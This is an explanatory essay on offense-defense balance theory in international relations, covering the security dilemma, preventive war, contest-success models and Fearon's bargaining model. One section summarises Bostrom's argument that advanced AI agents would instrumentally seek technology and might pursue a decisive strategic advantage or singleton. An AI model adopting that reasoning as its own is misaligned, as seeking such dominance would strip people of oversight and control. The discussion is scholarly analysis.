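# Offense-Defense Balance: Can a Technological Advance Weaken the State That Makes It?

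## Why might a stronger weapon make its holder less safe?

The *offense-defense balance* is a concept in international relations that describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, at a given level of forces. Scholars use it to explain why some periods see more wars and arms races than others. Even peaceful states have reason to fear one another when weapons make conquest easy, but they can relax when weapons make defense easy. Scholars disagree about how to measure the balance, but most start from the work of Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who set out the idea in the 1970s.

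A military advance can make the state that achieves it, the *holder*, less safe because of how rivals react. If other states carried on as before, the advance would normally just give the holder more options, since it could leave an unwanted weapon in storage. But they may not carry on as before in a *multipolar* world, which has three or more independent powers, none of which controls the rest. Rivals who expect the holder to be able to disarm them soon may arm, ally against it, or attack while they still can. The holder could lose more from these reactions than the weapon is worth, even if it never fires the weapon.

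### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In this field, *anarchy* means that no authority stands above states, not that there is chaos. Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* summarizes the two assumptions on which Kenneth Waltz, one of the field's most influential theorists, built his theory: states are the key actors in an anarchic system, and their primary motive is to survive. With no higher authority to protect it, each state has to look after its own survival.

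Under anarchy, even states that want only to keep what they have face a *security dilemma*, because the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Herz (1950) named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side without a common government fear attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This frightens the others, who then prepare for the worst, and the cycle can start even if no group wants conquest.

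Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a person can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars, but states seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy threatened every country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did mean its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat their own fleet already posed to German colonies and trade.

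Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and on *distinguishability*, meaning whether other states can tell defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones. Where defense has the advantage, a large gain in one state's security reduces the others' only slightly. So the puzzle does not arise for every military advance. Better fortifications at home should worry the neighbors far less than a weapon that can destroy their forces.

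Jervis also describes how a state's strength can lead others to arm against it. States that are hard to destroy usually make easier neighbors, since they can wait and see before reacting to a threat. The exception is a state that is safe because it is more powerful than most others. It can exploit them from a position of safety, and they have little leverage over it because it has little to lose if cooperation collapses. They therefore grow apprehensive and acquire more arms. Scholars call this reaction *balancing*, which means arming or allying against a threatening power. As McCallion (2024) describes it in *Grand strategy*, states balance to survive when rivals threaten to become overwhelmingly powerful. Alliance theorists disagree about how reliably this happens.

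### Deterrence and the ability to strike second

*Deterrence* means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses. In the 1950s many Western politicians and writers believed that nuclear weapons on both sides produced deterrence automatically. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that they did not, because a state deters an attack only if it could absorb one and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Strategists now call this ability a *second-strike capability*. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving would be about one in a million.

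Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and transmit the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's active defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An advance that reliably stopped the other side at any one of these hurdles would disarm it, even without a bigger bomb. Examples include a better way to find hidden launchers, a way to cut communications, and a very good missile defense. Some of these would look defensive to the state that built them.

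The same essay gives an example of a weapon that makes its holder less safe. The United States was planning to place Thor and Jupiter missiles at European bases close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter doubted that the missiles would survive a Soviet attack, so they would add little to retaliation, but they would have a strong capability for a surprise first strike. He warned that such a force would suggest an intention to attack (wrongly, he thought, in the case of democracies) and would tend to "provoke rather than to deter general war". Deterrence would then be harder, because the rest of the American force would have to make attacking look worse to Soviet leaders than waiting under the new threat. Wohlstetter inferred these incentives from the missiles' location and technical limits, not from a case of an actual attack.

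### Preemptive and preventive attack

Two motives for attacking first are easy to confuse. A state makes a *preemptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to attack, and a *preventive attack* because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up prevention as "better now than later". Leaders who preempt do not want a war but think one is imminent and hope to gain by moving first. Leaders who attack preventively want a war, or at least a strike, now because they fear a worse war or weaker bargaining power in the future. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive because it was meant to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

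If several powers joined to destroy a rival's weapons program before the weapon worked, newspapers might well call them a "preemptive coalition". Strictly, most such attacks would be preventive, because a rival that has not finished its weapon is not about to use it. An attack would be preemptive only if the weapon were ready and the coalition believed the rival was about to use it.

How the holder can reduce the danger depends on whether its rival fears an immediate attack or the holder's future power. A government that fears an attack this week may calm down if it sees the holder's forces stand down. That will not help much if it fears what the holder will be able to do in five years, under leaders who are not yet known.

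### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that an advance can weaken the state that makes it runs as follows.

1. The advance gives its holder, or will soon give it, the power to disarm its rivals.
2. The rivals can see this coming.
3. The holder cannot believably promise restraint.
4. The rivals can still act now at less cost than waiting would bring them.
5. One of them acts, or enough of them act together.

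Conclusion: the holder may be worse off than it would have been without the advance.

**The power to disarm.** Nuclear strategists widely believe that the superpowers' relations became more stable once both had reasonably secure second-strike forces, by the mid-1960s. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which technology had instead made submarines easy to track, warheads easier to destroy at a distance, and missile launches very hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have suffered fairly little damage, or might have believed so, and mutual fear could easily have led to a rush into all-out war. Bostrom also points out that a large enough arsenal of missiles in hardened silos, built to guarantee retaliation, could give its owner a safe first strike against the other side. A state can thus acquire a disarming capability while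 seeking a defensive one. In Bostrom's scenario, both sides have a motive to preempt because either can disarm the other. If only one state is about to gain this ability, however, its rivals' motive is mainly preventive and lasts only as long as they can still act.

An advance can provoke an attack to stop it only if another state notices it. Even able observers sometimes miss one. Wohlstetter recalls that the Nobel physicist P. M. S. Blackett, writing in 1956 from public information, thought it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, yet by 1958 the existence of such warheads was common knowledge. But secrecy may not protect the state making the advance. Jervis argues that where offense has the advantage, a state cannot safely wait for unambiguous evidence that another is building new weapons, so suspicion may be enough to make it react.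 Levy adds that leaders who do not know how far a rising state will get may judge by how fast it is rising. A sudden advance also leaves them less time to find allies, build up their own forces or reach an accommodation.

The holder of a stronger weapon could promise never to use it to coerce anyone, and might mean it. Rivals would still worry because, as Jervis writes, decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors". Leaders change their minds, new leaders take over, and new opportunities arise. When a state cannot make a believable promise not to use a future advantage, theorists say there is a *commitment problem*. Levy notes that in formal models of bargaining, this is one of only two or three ways in which rational states end up at war.

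The most serious difficulty for the argument that rivals will attack preventively is that attacking usually brings heavy losses. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. The United States did not attack to keep the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Britain did not fight the United States when American power overtook its own at the end of the nineteenth century. According to Levy, the motive for prevention grows with the size and permanence of the expected shift and with the chance of winning now with few losses. It shrinks if the threatened state can find allies, rearm or revive its economy. A limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. Weaker states rarely attack a stronger adversary whose lead is growing, although Japan did so in 1941. A state that is already far ahead may therefore be in less danger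 than one whose new weapon would take it from rough equality to dominance.

Levy, drawing on the political scientist Dale Copeland, expects preventive war to be less likely in a multipolar system than in one with two great powers. A declining state has a better chance of finding allies to deter its rival later, and a state that exhausts itself in a preventive war becomes vulnerable to third parties. So having more rivals may not mean facing more attackers. This argument is somewhat weaker if the weapon's holder will be able to disarm all its rivals together. Allies would then be of little use for deterrence, and third parties under the same threat would have less reason to exploit the attacker's weakness.

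**Somebody acts.** The first four premises could all be true and the holder might still not be attacked. When several states share a motive to attack, each may hold back because it would prefer that another do the fighting, which theorists call *buck-passing*. Leaders also consider more than their chances of winning. In 1936, when Germany was still weak enough for a preventive war to look feasible, Britain and France did not start one. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, attributes this partly to fear that even a victory would leave an unstable and illegitimate order behind. Levy can think of no historical case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war.

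For the conclusion to hold, an attack does not have to be likely. Let *N* be the holder's security with no advance, *M* its security if the advance matures undisturbed, and *A* its security if rivals attack first, with *M* greater than *N* and *N* greater than *A*. If the chance of attack is *p*, the holder expects to lose by advancing whenever

*p* > (*M* − *N*) / (*M* − *A*).

Suppose *M* is 100 and *A* is 0. A state that is already fairly safe, with *N* at 90, loses on average once the chance of attack passes 10%. A state in serious danger, with *N* at 40, can accept a chance of up to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what would happen without the advance, which is often what people disagree about. Jervis cites the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides in effect assumed very different values of *N*. Opponents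 thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

### Is better technology always worth having?

The question matters for long-term strategy because it is natural to assume that almost any agent, whatever it wants, benefits from improving its technology. Bostrom (2012) defends a version of this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will*, in a discussion of advanced artificial agents. He argues that agents with a wide range of final goals will often have *instrumental* reasons to seek better technology, that is, reasons to want it as a means to something else. At its simplest, better technology means more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs the agents value.

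His claim has two qualifications. An agent has to weigh a technology's benefits against the effort and expense of obtaining it, learning to use it and fitting it in with what the agent already has. Whether a technology is good also depends on whose point of view one takes. The Luddite handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanized looms, even though the looms were efficient.

Bostrom's firmest statement concerns a *singleton*, which he defines in an earlier note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. In the 2012 paper, he argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world as it prefers. He adds in a footnote that some present reasons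 for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to it. A singleton has no rivals, so it would not face the pressure that can lead a state to build a weapon it would rather nobody had, because it does not want to be the only one without it.

Bostrom claims much less about agents that do face rivals. If a superintelligence cannot rule out that other powerful ones exist, he writes, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", and may qualify them in important ways. He does not say whether the reason to seek better technology survives when there are rivals. The five-premise argument is one way to fill that gap. Rivals give an agent a reason to advance, since they may do so first, and a reason to hold back, since they may attack it for trying.

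An agent could escape both pressures by becoming a singleton, and Bostrom considers a decisive lead from a technological breakthrough a plausible way to do so. The leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. Strategists call a lead that lets a single actor impose its will on all others, and keep doing so, a *decisive strategic advantage*. But Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be risky and bring heavy losses in a multipolar world where opponents also have significant power. Before its lead becomes decisive, the agent has to pass through a *window of vulnerability*, when rivals can see the advance but it does not yet protect the agent.

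## What does it mean for technology to favor attack or defense?

Whether rivals can exploit a window of vulnerability depends partly on how hard it is to attack successfully while the window is open. *Offense-defense theory* is the study of what makes attack easy or hard and how much this affects the risk of war. Its main prediction is that wars are more common when conquest is easy.

The modern theory began with two works by American political scientists, George Quester's *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) and Jervis's article on the security dilemma (1978). A collection of readings from Harvard's Belfer Center presents them together as the theory's foundations. Quester traced the balance through military history, including the mass armies of revolutionary France, and suggested that states attack less when they expect conquest to be hard. He and many later writers used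 the rule of thumb that inventions that add mobility help attackers, who have to advance, while inventions that add firepower help defenders, who have to stop them. Jervis concentrated on how the balance affects states that don't want to conquer anyone.

### Jervis's two questions

Jervis splits the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack or to defend against an attack.

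The first question matters most for arms races. Suppose a state can cancel each dollar of a rival's new spending with 50 cents of its own, and the rival can do the same in return. If the rival adds $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival with $25 million, and so on, until the race stops after adding about $200 million in total. If it takes $1.20 to cancel each dollar, each response is larger than the increase that provoked it, and the race doesn't stop on its own. These figures are invented to illustrate Jervis's reasoning that a strong defense lets both sides settle at a stable level of arms.

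The second question matters most in a crisis. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later proposed treating it as a separate concept, first-strike advantage. Most writers on the balance have focused on cost.

Jervis thinks that technology and geography together determine whether attack or defense has the advantage. Anything that makes an attacker travel farther, slows it down or exposes it on the way helps the defender. Oceans, rivers and mountains do this, and states have tried to create similar obstacles. Russia built its railroads to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which complicated supply for invaders, and for Russia when it invaded others. Because geography matters too, a weapon that favors attack on an open plain may make little difference to an island.

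Nuclear weapons are hard to classify this way. Nobody can block a large nuclear attack, so offense literally has the advantage. But Jervis argues that when both sides have a second-strike capability, the results are the same as if defense had the advantage. Security is fairly cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by striking first.

### Four possible worlds

Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, meaning whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If they do, peaceful states can recognize one another by the weapons they buy, get some warning when a neighbor starts arming for conquest, and agree to ban offensive weapons. His clearest examples of defensive weapons are those that cannot move into enemy territory, such as fortifications and fixed guns. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Short-range fighters and anti-aircraft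 missiles fall in between, since they can protect a homeland or cover an advancing army.

Deterrence reverses some of these labels. A system that protects cities becomes offensive, because a state that can protect its population could attack without much fear of retaliation. In 1978, Jervis counted submarine-launched missiles as defensive, because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. He saw the technology used to hunt submarines as the threat.

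The two variables together give four worlds.

| World | Advantage | Can others tell defensive from offensive postures? | What Jervis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offense | No | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, arms races are likely, and crises turn into wars. |
| 2 | Defense | No | A milder security dilemma. Peaceful states can often all be secure at once. |
| 3 | Offense | Yes | Perhaps no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get warning of it. |
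| 4 | Defense | Yes | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

Jervis thinks the second world comes closest to most periods of history. Attackers usually face fortifications and other obstacles, but the armies behind those defenses can also attack. No real case fits the first world completely, but Europe before 1914 resembled it, mainly because its leaders believed that offense had the advantage.

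Jervis's nuclear example of his third world shows why distinguishability may not be enough to reassure rivals. Two powers both rely on submarines for retaliation, and both have become very good at finding them, much as in the alternative Cold War that Bostrom imagined. Either power could show restraint by doing without anti-submarine forces. But a government that knows it would never attack may still want those forces to protect its cities from the other side's missiles, and may not see why they should alarm anyone. Jervis thought this world was unlikely to arise, and that it could easily become unstable if it did.

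### Measuring the balance

"Easier" is too vague to test, so later scholars proposed measures. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) offers two. One is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with equal resources. The other is the resource advantage an aggressor would need for a given chance of conquest. Glaser and Kaufmann instead divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher ratio is better for the defender.

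Suppose a state has spent $10 billion on the forces that guard its border, and its neighbor would need forces costing $30 billion to take territory from it. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 3. The neighbor can afford only $20 billion, so it cannot succeed. Then both states adopt better artillery, and the cost of a successful attack falls to $15 billion. The ratio is now 1.5. Attacking still costs 50% more than defending, but the neighbor can now afford to take territory, even though neither state's budget has changed.

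This is why "offense-dominant" normally describes a time when conquest is easier than usual. As Van Evera points out, conquest is almost never easier than defense. A standard criticism is that the theory explains little because the balance always favors the defense. The artillery example suggests an answer, since a fall from 3 to 1.5 can matter a great deal even though defenders keep an edge throughout.

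A low ratio also makes changes in relative strength more dangerous. Van Evera considers two states, one with twice the forces of the other, whose positions then reverse. If an attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage, neither state could conquer the other before or after the reversal. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, each could conquer the other while it was ahead. In the second case, a state that expects to fall behind has a reason for preventive war that it would lack if defense were stronger.

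Scholars disagree about what the balance should include. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, distinguishes "core" definitions, which cover only technology, from broad ones. Van Evera's definition, among the broadest, includes military doctrine, where states station their forces, geography, governments' popularity, and whether other states will come to a victim's aid. Under this definition, the balance can shift toward offense because an ally has turned isolationist, even if no weapon has changed. According to Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, critics complain that including so many factors makes the balance impossible to measure and the claim that easy conquest causes war nearly tautological. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is more useful for judging a new technology because it separates the weapon's effect from an ally's decision to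 stay out.

### What happens when both sides invest more

In one common definition, the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same. If the defender spends $2 million, for example, the attacker may need more or less than $6 million.

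They start from a *contest success function*, a formula that turns each side's investment into an expected result. If *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's and *S* the attacker's success, then

expected *S* = *F*(*A*, *D*).

Success can be a win or loss, or a quantity such as the area captured. The function yields two measures. The *ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment *D* divided by the smallest attacker's investment *A* that achieves a chosen level of success. It is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack. The *success-from-a-ratio* is the attacker's expected success when the two investments are in a fixed ratio. At equal spending it is *F*(*D*, *D*), which generalizes Van Evera's first measure.

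In a ground invasion, an army tries to break through a border that it can attack at *N* points. Only a limited force can usefully fight at one point, because crowded troops hamper one another and suffer more from artillery. To break through, the attacker has to destroy every defender at that point, losing *B* units for each defending unit. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it does best to spread its forces evenly. The attacker does best to send the largest useful force to as many points as it can.

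Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten points, a *B* of 2, and a limit of one unit per point. An attacker with a whole number of units, up to ten, can then get through with

*S* = *A* × (1 − 2*D*/10),

or with nothing once the bracket falls to zero. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at the point of attack. The attacker loses two tenths there, and 0.8 gets through. With two units each, the attacker strikes at two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit everywhere, and destroying it would cost the attacker a full unit, which is all that fits. From then on no army can break through, however large it is.

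**The software vulnerability.** The second model concerns *zero-days*, flaws in software that its developers and users do not know about. A system contains *N* such flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, and each unit of effort finds one. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that defenders have missed, so up to the point where either side has found everything,

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

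Suppose there are ten flaws. If the attacker and defender each put in one unit of effort, the attacker finds one flaw and there is a 90% chance that the defender has missed it, so *S* is 0.9. If they each put in five units, the attacker finds five flaws, and on average the defender has missed half of them.

These are the results at equal investment:

| Investment by each side | Units that break through the border | Usable flaws the attacker holds |
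|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, growth in investment first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. At low levels of investment, the defense has many gaps, and extra investment lets the attacker use more of them. But the number of gaps is finite, and the defender eventually covers them all. The pattern also requires that the defender can hold any point it fully covers.

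Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and a ship fires ten interceptors at ten missiles, two missiles get past on average. With a hundred of each, twenty do. To keep that number from growing, the ship would need a virtual wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drone swarms might do better because they can hover and coordinate their movements.

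The models are very simple. They assume, for example, that neither side sends reinforcements to the border and that programmers add no new flaws during the search for existing ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these and other assumptions and found that the basic mechanism still generally held. A far more detailed model of land combat, with several dozen parameters, gives the same pattern for invasions. The historical evidence is only illustrative. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications. France had not extended the line along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

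A new technology can affect the balance just by making weapons cheaper and more numerous, even if they work the same way as before. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example is automated tools for finding software flaws. They expect such tools to help attackers at first and defenders in the long run, provided that defenders come to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Tools that lead both sides to the same flaws would favor defenders sooner.

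All this assumes that both sides' investments grow together. If only the holder's investment grows, its rivals become less safe. In the invasion model, if an attacker goes from two units to four while the defender stays at two, the force that gets through doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. An advance that would protect everyone once widespread can therefore still threaten other states while only one has it.

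### Are weapons offensive or defensive at all?

Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. The political scientist Keir Lieber, whose critique Blagden summarizes, rejects for similar reasons the rule of thumb that mobility favors attack and firepower favors defense. Defenders also need mobility to reinforce threatened points and to counterattack, and attackers need firepower to break through.

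Jervis replies that some cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. Heavy mobile artillery is more useful for breaking fortified lines than for holding them. France needed tanks in 1940 only because Germany had them, whereas Germany would have needed them even if France had none. The offense-defense balance is also a separate matter from whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. A weapon that serves both purposes can still lower the cost of attack, as the artillery did in the example above.

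The objection is a more serious problem for the idea that states can show peaceful intentions through the weapons they buy. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, lists four reasons why a state that wants only security might buy offensive forces: offense may have a great advantage, the state may have promised to protect allies, it may need to retake lost territory, or it may want to deter attack by threatening a counteroffensive. A rival that sees the purchase cannot tell whether the buyer has one of these reasons or wants conquest.

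Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues that a theory explains too little if it leaves out how armies use their weapons. Van Evera, for example, credits Germany's defeat of France to blitzkrieg, a doctrine that combined tanks and infantry effectively, and Jervis cites the view that a properly concentrated French armored reserve could have turned the breakthrough into a disaster for Germany. Glaser and Kaufmann answer that the balance should assume that states make the best use of the technology and terrain they have, because otherwise it would describe how competent particular armies are. Their approach is tidier, but it is hard to apply to a new weapon because nobody yet knows its best use. The ratio may also describe a threat that won't appear for years, until armies learn to use the weapon well.

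Leaders also misjudge the balance. Van Evera accepts this and offers a second version of the theory, in which governments that believe offense is strong act as if it were. This protects the theory from many counterexamples but weakens the link between technology and war, because the same weapons can produce different behavior depending on what leaders believe about them. Rivals of a state with a new weapon may therefore react to a disarming capability that the state does not have.

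### Does the balance predict war?

Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since the late eighteenth century. For each period, he judged whether conditions favored aggressors or defenders, what leaders believed, and how much the great powers fought.

| Period | Conditions favored | Leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
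| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–1945 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The amount of war closely follows beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and follows the actual balance more loosely. Van Evera adds that Prussia and later Germany, which had exposed borders and tempting opportunities to attack, started the largest number of major wars. Britain and the United States, which were protected by seas, joined several but were less inclined to start them.

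This is weaker evidence about technology than it may seem. The entries combine military conditions with diplomatic ones. For example, Van Evera rates military conditions between 1856 and 1871 as mixed, and aggressors had the advantage mainly because Britain and Russia did not intervene. He judges that military conditions alone favored defenders in five of the eight periods. The amount of war was low in three of those five, medium in one and high in one. The last row also depends on counting nuclear deterrence as defense, whereas the political scientist Karen Ruth Adams, whom Blagden cites, argues that it is a separate category. The ratings are also one scholar's estimates, and he already knew the outcomes when he made them.

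A second test, on ancient China, has a similar problem. Van Evera finds that wars became more savage between 722 and 221 BCE as mass infantry and better siege engines strengthened offense. But part of his evidence for stronger offense is that conquest reduced the number of states from about two hundred to one, and successful conquest is close to what the theory is supposed to explain.

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Glaser cites a 1995 paper by James Fearon, an American political scientist, who compared long historical periods since 1648 and found that the frequency of war ran counter to the theory. Fearon's explanation was that if offense is strong, a state that starts a war runs a greater risk of total defeat, so cautious leaders may hold back. Van Evera finds the logic sound but knows of very few policymakers who reasoned that way. Lynn-Jones reports that by 2000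 several critics had tested the theory against battle outcomes or the frequency of wars and judged that it failed, and one proposed abandoning it.

Lynn-Jones draws the milder conclusion that scholars should stop looking for one balance and one theory, because they define the balance in different ways and it can differ between the whole world, a region and a single pair of states. This is reasonable, since an average for all of Europe is little help in judging whether one state could disarm another. But allowing several balances also makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can answer each failed test by pointing to a different balance.

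Lieber studied Prussia's decisions to fight its wars of unification between 1864 and 1871 and Germany's decisions to go to war in 1914 and 1939. He argues that in each case leaders attacked to improve their state's long-term position and adapted the available technology to that purpose. He calls this "technological opportunism". If he is right, technology did not push these governments into wars they would otherwise have avoided.

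Blagden accepts much of this but thinks it gives the balance the wrong causal role. In Blagden's view, the motive for war comes from something else, such as fear, ambition or a territorial dispute, and the balance helps determine whether a state with a motive expects an attack to be worthwhile. That makes the balance an *intervening variable*, a condition that lies between a cause and its effect. For example, a government may want to be rid of a rival but still not attack because an ocean separates them.

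Studying wars alone cannot easily settle whether the offense-defense balance affects war, because in every war that happened at least one side thought conditions were good enough to take the risk. Blagden therefore turns to *offensive realists*, who think that great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. These theorists tend to dismiss the balance, yet they hold that oceans limit conquest, that armored breakthroughs make it feasible, and that nuclear powers keep looking for ways to disarm one another. Each claim depends on how easy it is to attack, so even the theory's opponents rely on the idea, though this does not show how strongly the balance affects war.

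He agrees with Lieber that a state cannot prove peaceful intentions by adopting a defensive posture, because an aggressor could adopt the same posture as a disguise and any government can later use its forces differently. A state with a technological advance may therefore alarm its rivals even if it builds only what looks defensive.

If Blagden is right, the prospect of a new weapon may give a rival a motive to attack, but whether attacking is practical depends on how hard it is with existing weapons. A state that is hard to invade or bomb with current technology therefore has less to fear while its new weapon is unfinished, even if that weapon will later make attack easy.

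## Why would a rival attack first?

War destroys things that both sides value, even where attacking is easy. Two governments that agree on how a war would probably go should therefore be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Why do they sometimes fail to find one? *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calls this question the inefficiency puzzle of war.

A rival might attack a state with a new weapon for two main reasons. The first is a large first-strike advantage, which can leave no settlement that both sides would keep. The second is a commitment problem, which can have the same effect because the holder cannot credibly promise not to use its future power. Both are easiest to see with only two states, the holder (A) and its rival (B).

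### Can fear alone start a war?

Suppose that A and B both prefer peace, but each would rather strike first than second if war is coming. B worries that A may attack. A knows this, and worries that B will attack out of fear. B can work that out too. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist and nuclear strategist Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could turn a small risk of war into a large one even if both sides calculated rationally.

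An invented example shows how the risk of attack could grow. Two governments each see a 5% chance that the other will attack whatever happens, and neither knows how nervous the other is. There is a further 10% chance that the other is nervous enough to attack if it faces a 5% risk itself, so the total risk is 15%. If there is another 20% chance that the other would attack at a risk of 15%, the total rises to 35%, and it may keep rising. But if even a nervous government would attack only if the risk reached 30%, the total stays at 5%.

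*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) cites an earlier article in which Powell argued that rational governments could not end up in this spiral. Fearon thinks that if each side would attack only because it expected the other to, the two could solve the problem by talking. Talking helps less in the example above, because a government that meant to attack would offer the same assurances as one that did not.

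Fearon considers a harder case, in which each side would like to attack even if it were sure the other would not. Two gunslingers would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often prevent cheating by threatening to retaliate next time, but that threat fails here because the victim would be dead.

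### When striking first pays too well

Fearon's model shows how large the temptation to strike first must be for a rival to attack. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in total, such as a disputed territory, and A's share is *x*. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A wins with probability *f* if it strikes first, and with a lower probability *s* if B does.

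By attacking, A can expect *f* − *a*, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at least that much. B can expect (1 − *s*) − *b* by attacking, so it keeps the peace only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least that much. Neither side attacks, then, if

*f* − *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *s* + *b*.

Such a division exists only if the gain from striking first, *f* − *s*, is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, *a* + *b*.

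Suppose each side loses 0.15 by going to war, and that A wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A needs a share of at least 0.45, and B will let it have up to 0.55, so any share for A from 0.45 to 0.55 keeps the peace. Now A acquires a weapon that raises its chance of winning with a first strike to 0.8. The weapon does nothing for A if B strikes first, perhaps because B's attack would destroy it on the ground. A now needs at least 0.65, but B will still allow only 0.55, so no division keeps the peace.

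The weapon has also left A worse off. If each side is equally likely to strike first, A's chance of winning is 0.6, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4. After subtracting losses from the war, A can expect 0.45, compared with about 0.50 in peace. B falls further, from about 0.50 to 0.25, but that helps A only if A values B's losses for their own sake. A gains only if its chance of striking first is above 62.5%. The Thor and Jupiter missiles that Wohlstetter criticized were weapons of this kind.

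The trouble comes from the gap between A's two chances of winning. Other weapons could make A just as strong, or safer, without widening it:

| A's new weapon | A's chance of winning if A strikes first | A's chance of winning if B strikes first | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Useful only in a first strike | 0.8 | 0.4 | None |
| Equally useful either way | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
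| Protects A's forces from a first strike | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

If the weapon helps A equally whether A attacks or is attacked, A can demand more, and B does better to concede than to fight. If it only protects A's forces, there are more settlements that both sides prefer to war. Both results assume that B does not expect the weapon. If B does expect it, B may attack before it is ready, even if striking first gives no military advantage.

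Fearon's condition applies only when attacking first improves a state's chance of winning. If attackers merely suffer smaller losses in a war than defenders do, the range of peaceful divisions both sides would accept shrinks, but the gunslingers' problem does not arise.

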